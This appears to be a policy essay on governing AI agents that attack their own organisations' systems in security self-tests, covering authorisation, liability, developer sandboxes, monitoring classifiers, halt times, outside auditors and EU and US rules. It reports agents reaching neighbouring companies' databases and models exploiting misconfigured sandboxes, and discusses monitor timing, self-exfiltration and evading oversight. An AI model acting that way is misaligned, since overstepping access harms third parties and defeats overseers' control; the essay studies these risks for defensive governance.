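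Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers flaws that the company finds in open-source software, and in closed-source software that it has authorisation to examine.

An institute that wanted to repeat AISI's exercise might need agreement from several other organisations, starting with its cloud provider. Amazon's policy lets customers attack their own set-up on a list of services without asking, but not the underlying infrastructure or other customers' systems. The company that supplies the model may also have to approve its use for attacks, particularly with reduced safeguards. Developers with confidential files on the platform have an interest too, because another company's model might read them. Getting these agreements could easily take longer than a two-week sprint.

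### The system next door

Suppose an agent is told to test a research platform and uses a working password to enter a neighbouring company's database. To the company's staff, this looks like a criminal break-in, because they don't know that an institute is running a test or that the agent isn't trying to sell what it reads. If they notice the intrusion, they have to investigate, replace their credentials and perhaps notify their customers, all at the company's expense. Some victims of the 2026 evaluation incidents did not notice.

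Criminal law gives this neighbour little protection, because it requires a guilty mind. The agent isn't a person and can't commit the offence, and the institute's staff neither intended the access nor knew about it. Even Britain's offence of recklessly impairing a computer requires the person to know that the act was unauthorised. An operator who learned where the agent was and let it continue could be criminally liable, which is a good reason to be able to stop it quickly.

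The neighbour could instead sue for negligence, but it would have to show that the institute owed it a duty of care and breached it. After the published incidents of 2026, the institute would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen an agent going beyond the systems it was permitted to test. Its best defence would be a record of its precautions, such as blocked connections, a written list of permitted systems, and someone monitoring the run who could stop it.

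Contracts can settle some of this beforehand. An organisation about to run a test could give its cloud provider and main suppliers a contact who answers at any hour, and agree to pay for any investigation its agents cause. This would not help anyone on the internet who has no contract with the organisation, so the network has to block agents from reaching them.

### The limits that organisations have published

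Anthropic now requires such precautions from organisations that evaluate its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. They must check the isolation before every evaluation, keep the evaluation offline by default, define what the model may access, and monitor it continuously, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026). OpenAI described its own arrangements in November, and 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) sets them out stage by stage. The table compares them with AISI's self-test and the university study in which ARTEMIS competed against professionals.

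| | Target | Internet | Human approval | Monitoring | Power to halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's self-test | Staging copy | Not stated | Each action, in one of the three approaches | Same alarms as the live platform | Not stated |
| OpenAI, research environments | Isolated systems | Blocked | No review of every action during training | All frontier-model activity | Automatic if a model reaches the internet; otherwise within 35 seconds of a decision |
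| OpenAI, models in staff use | Live company systems | Allowed | Risky coding actions go back to the user | All frontier-model activity | Not stated |
| Anthropic, outside testing partners | Hardened sandbox | Off by default | Boundaries agreed beforehand | Continuous | Not stated |
| Anthropic, its own hacking evaluations | Sandbox, with stronger isolation for high-risk tests | Unexpected access triggers a block | A person receives an alert after a block | Real-time classifier | Classifier ends the task |
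| University study | Live network | Not stated | None for each action | A researcher and the IT department | The researcher could stop the agents |

The two OpenAI rows are very different because a model that leaves the research environment for staff use can access the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI treats this as a large change in risk and then relies more on the model's good behaviour. Its standing operation for finding vulnerabilities presumably belongs mostly in the staff-use row, since the agents need to see the company's real code and settings.

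AISI's supervised sessions had the tightest human control in the table, but nobody could approve every action of thousands of agents. OpenAI's Auto-Review, which staff must normally run when they use Codex, is a compromise that checks each action and sends only the dangerous-looking ones to a person for approval. But nearly all of a testing agent's actions look dangerous, so that person might soon approve them without much thought.

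Anthropic's classifier poses a similar problem. It intervenes when a model aggressively probes its environment or tries to escape, but Anthropic also asks unreleased models to search its isolation software for escape routes. Under its normal settings, the classifier would end those tests almost at once, so Anthropic must relax it or set different boundaries for the tests. Permission to grant that exemption is one of the most important in the company, and a testing agent should not be able to access the setting.

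Partners should check the isolation every time they run a test, because a changed setting may create an opening in a sandbox that was previously sound. Anthropic's review of recent evaluations found no case in which a model had broken through the sandbox to reach unauthorised outside systems, but it found several badly configured sandboxes that models had exploited without compromising any outside system.

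Nearly all of these limits are self-imposed, and their authors can relax them.

### Thirty-five seconds from when?

OpenAI halts its models through a central system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system stops that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and it is built to stop the models if the system itself goes down. The stop happens on the servers that run the model, so it doesn't depend on researchers building a stop button into each experiment. 日本時事新聞 attributes the delay to the servers keeping a temporary record of each job's permission to run. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

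In September, a person acknowledged the alert within 18 minutes, but the model ran for about two and a half hours. If that person had immediately decided to stop the model and the halt had taken 35 seconds, the run would have ended in under 19 minutes.

The halt takes only 3% of those 19 minutes and detection takes nearly all the rest, so a faster halt would hardly change the total. OpenAI now has an automatic stop for when a model accesses the internet. This removes the wait for a person to look at the alert, but it can't stop misbehaviour that the monitors don't recognise.

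The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and stops a run if staff can't clear the flag in that window. Half an hour is much less than the 15 hours that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed to break into AISI's hardest simulated network, but an agent could read an answer key well within it. A self-test should therefore put its slowest controls around systems where an agent still has many steps to go, and automatic blocks around the most important files.

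Cost is a weaker reason not to monitor. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the models being monitored. If the same ratio applied to AISI's sprint, which spent less than £1,000 on tokens, monitoring would have added less than £200. For a test of 300 billion tokens at the £1.50 per million assumed earlier, it would add £90,000, a substantial sum but a small part of the budget of a company that trains frontier models.

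Control Room covers research workloads, which may not include a sprint against the company's ordinary systems. OpenAI should say whether Control Room can halt such a sprint too. An evaluator that rents a model doesn't have Control Room, but it can cut the agent's network connection or cancel its credentials. It should practise doing so before the test, with the agent running.

### Who gives the order inside an organisation

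Someone still has to decide whether to start a self-test and when to stop it. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group may review decisions to move a model from research to staff use, and from staff use to release. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees this arrangement. Any employee can nominate an incident for publication, and the advisory group settles disputes about whether to publish it. These procedures are useful for models, but a self-test also needs someone responsible for the system being tested, because a group that understands model behaviour may not know that a particular server holds other companies' files.

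The head of the team running the test and the owner of the target should both authorise it. The team head wants interesting results, and may be slow to stop an agent that is close to finding something. The owner has the opposite bias, and may exclude the old systems that most need testing. If both must sign, each has to explain the scope to someone with a reason to object. A third person, on duty during the test, should be able to halt it without asking either of them.

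OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* offers a possible format for that explanation. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular activity is safe enough. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI thinks something like this should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but admits it can't yet make one as rigorous as an aviation engineer would. A self-test is easier to describe than a training run because it has a fixed target and an end date. A short case might state what the agent can reach, why it can't reach anything else, how staff would know if it did, and how long they would need to stop it. An outsider could then check each claim.

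### Who checks the checker

In-house teams will do most of the checking, because they know the systems and can start today. But they share a budget, a manager and a set of assumptions with the people they are checking. OpenAI, for example, found flaws in the isolation of its training systems and then decided for itself, perhaps correctly, that the repairs were good enough.

Government institutes are more independent of developers. CAISI's July 2025 test of ChatGPT Agent is a good small example because its testers kept investigating flaws that they had nearly dismissed. The attack that finally worked combined ordinary software weaknesses with a way of misleading the agent, so it required people who knew both software security and AI agents. OpenAI calls the work "a preliminary step into a new domain".

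AISI's parallel work on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse is closer to the follow-up a self-test needs. The two organisations met about once a week from May to August 2025. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked again. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports. By the end, its team needed sophisticated techniques to find an attack that worked generally, and set off many alarms while doing so. This is evidence of improvement from someone other than the company that made the repairs, although the public account comes from OpenAI.

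Both projects examined products and safeguards, but neither gave a government team access to the network where OpenAI keeps its weights. Both were voluntary, so OpenAI could decline to give access next time.

METR's October 2026 review of how OpenAI monitors its internal agents shows that a nonprofit can also find gaps when a developer gives it deep access. Nonprofits have fewer commercial reasons to be lenient than a security firm hoping for another contract. But they are small, and most need developers' cooperation for their other research, which a public quarrel could jeopardize.

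Paid auditors can grow in number to meet demand, but the company under examination usually chooses and pays them. Financial auditing has the same weakness and manages it with licences, professional standards and liability for bad work. AI auditing is only starting to develop these safeguards. OpenAI announced support for two California bills on the subject: SB 813, on the infrastructure for independent safety assessments, and AB 1405, on standards for AI auditors. The need for a bill on standards suggests that not everyone agrees on them yet.

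These groups are better at different parts of the work. An institute with security clearances might inspect the defences around weights, a nonprofit might examine how the agents behaved, and an auditor could confirm that every serious finding has been fixed and the fix retested. Neither AISI nor OpenAI has let outsiders confirm this for their own exercises.

The evaluators need checking too. AISI published its self-test with no outside verification. A developer could not inspect the institute without creating a conflict of interest, but another part of government could do it. GovAssure, the programme under which British departments already submit critical systems to independent assessors, would be a natural place to start. A nonprofit evaluator would have to find and pay a security firm that doesn't also work for the companies it evaluates, and there may not be many.

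### What the rules require

The European Union has the most specific rules. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the models and their physical infrastructure against attack, and to report serious incidents. According to Fortune (2026), the Act also requires the kind of safety policy that OpenAI had adopted voluntarily. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it while Meta refused.

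The code treats a model as a possible insider. It explicitly lists self-exfiltration and sabotage by models among insider threats, and recommends sandboxes alongside background checks on staff. Signatories should also verify their defences through methods such as outside reviews, attack exercises and bug bounties. The code does not say whether an AI agent may carry out the attack exercise, or what extra limits would then apply. So a developer can count a self-test towards its duties without taking any special precautions with the agent.

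California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights from theft by insiders or outsiders, use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and manage the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. The law doesn't require an outside audit or mention AI-run security testing.

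The EU code and the California law differ on what a developer must report if a testing agent copies the company's weights to an outside server. Under the EU code, self-exfiltration is a serious cybersecurity breach, and a signatory must report it within five days. In California, theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. Deceiving the developer to defeat its controls can also count, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but the law excludes deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it. A self-test is designed to find weak security, so it is unclear whether this exclusion would apply.

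OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets both sets of rules, has a related gap. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", those it uses internally, where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight. The strongest testing agent will often be an unreleased model, so the framework may not cover it. OpenAI could fix this by stating that the framework covers any model it uses to test its own defences.

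Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits don't begin until 2028. If auditors check only whether a developer has followed its own published framework, they won't examine self-testing unless the framework covers it.

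The White House accord is voluntary and moves faster. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). The minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Rules for agents that attack their own company would fit well in those standards, and six signatories with recent experience could help write them.

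All four instruments are aimed at developers. Under the EU code, outside evaluators appointed by a signatory should have suitable information security, but the code leaves the details open. SB 53 puts no security duties on evaluators. An institute that trains no frontier model can therefore hold several developers' secrets without falling under the rules that bind each of them. For now, its obligations come mostly from ordinary data and secrecy laws and from its contracts with developers. Anthropic's new conditions for testing partners are a start, but they protect the outside world from the model under test. A developer would need further terms to protect the files it has shared from an agent used to test the evaluator's own systems.
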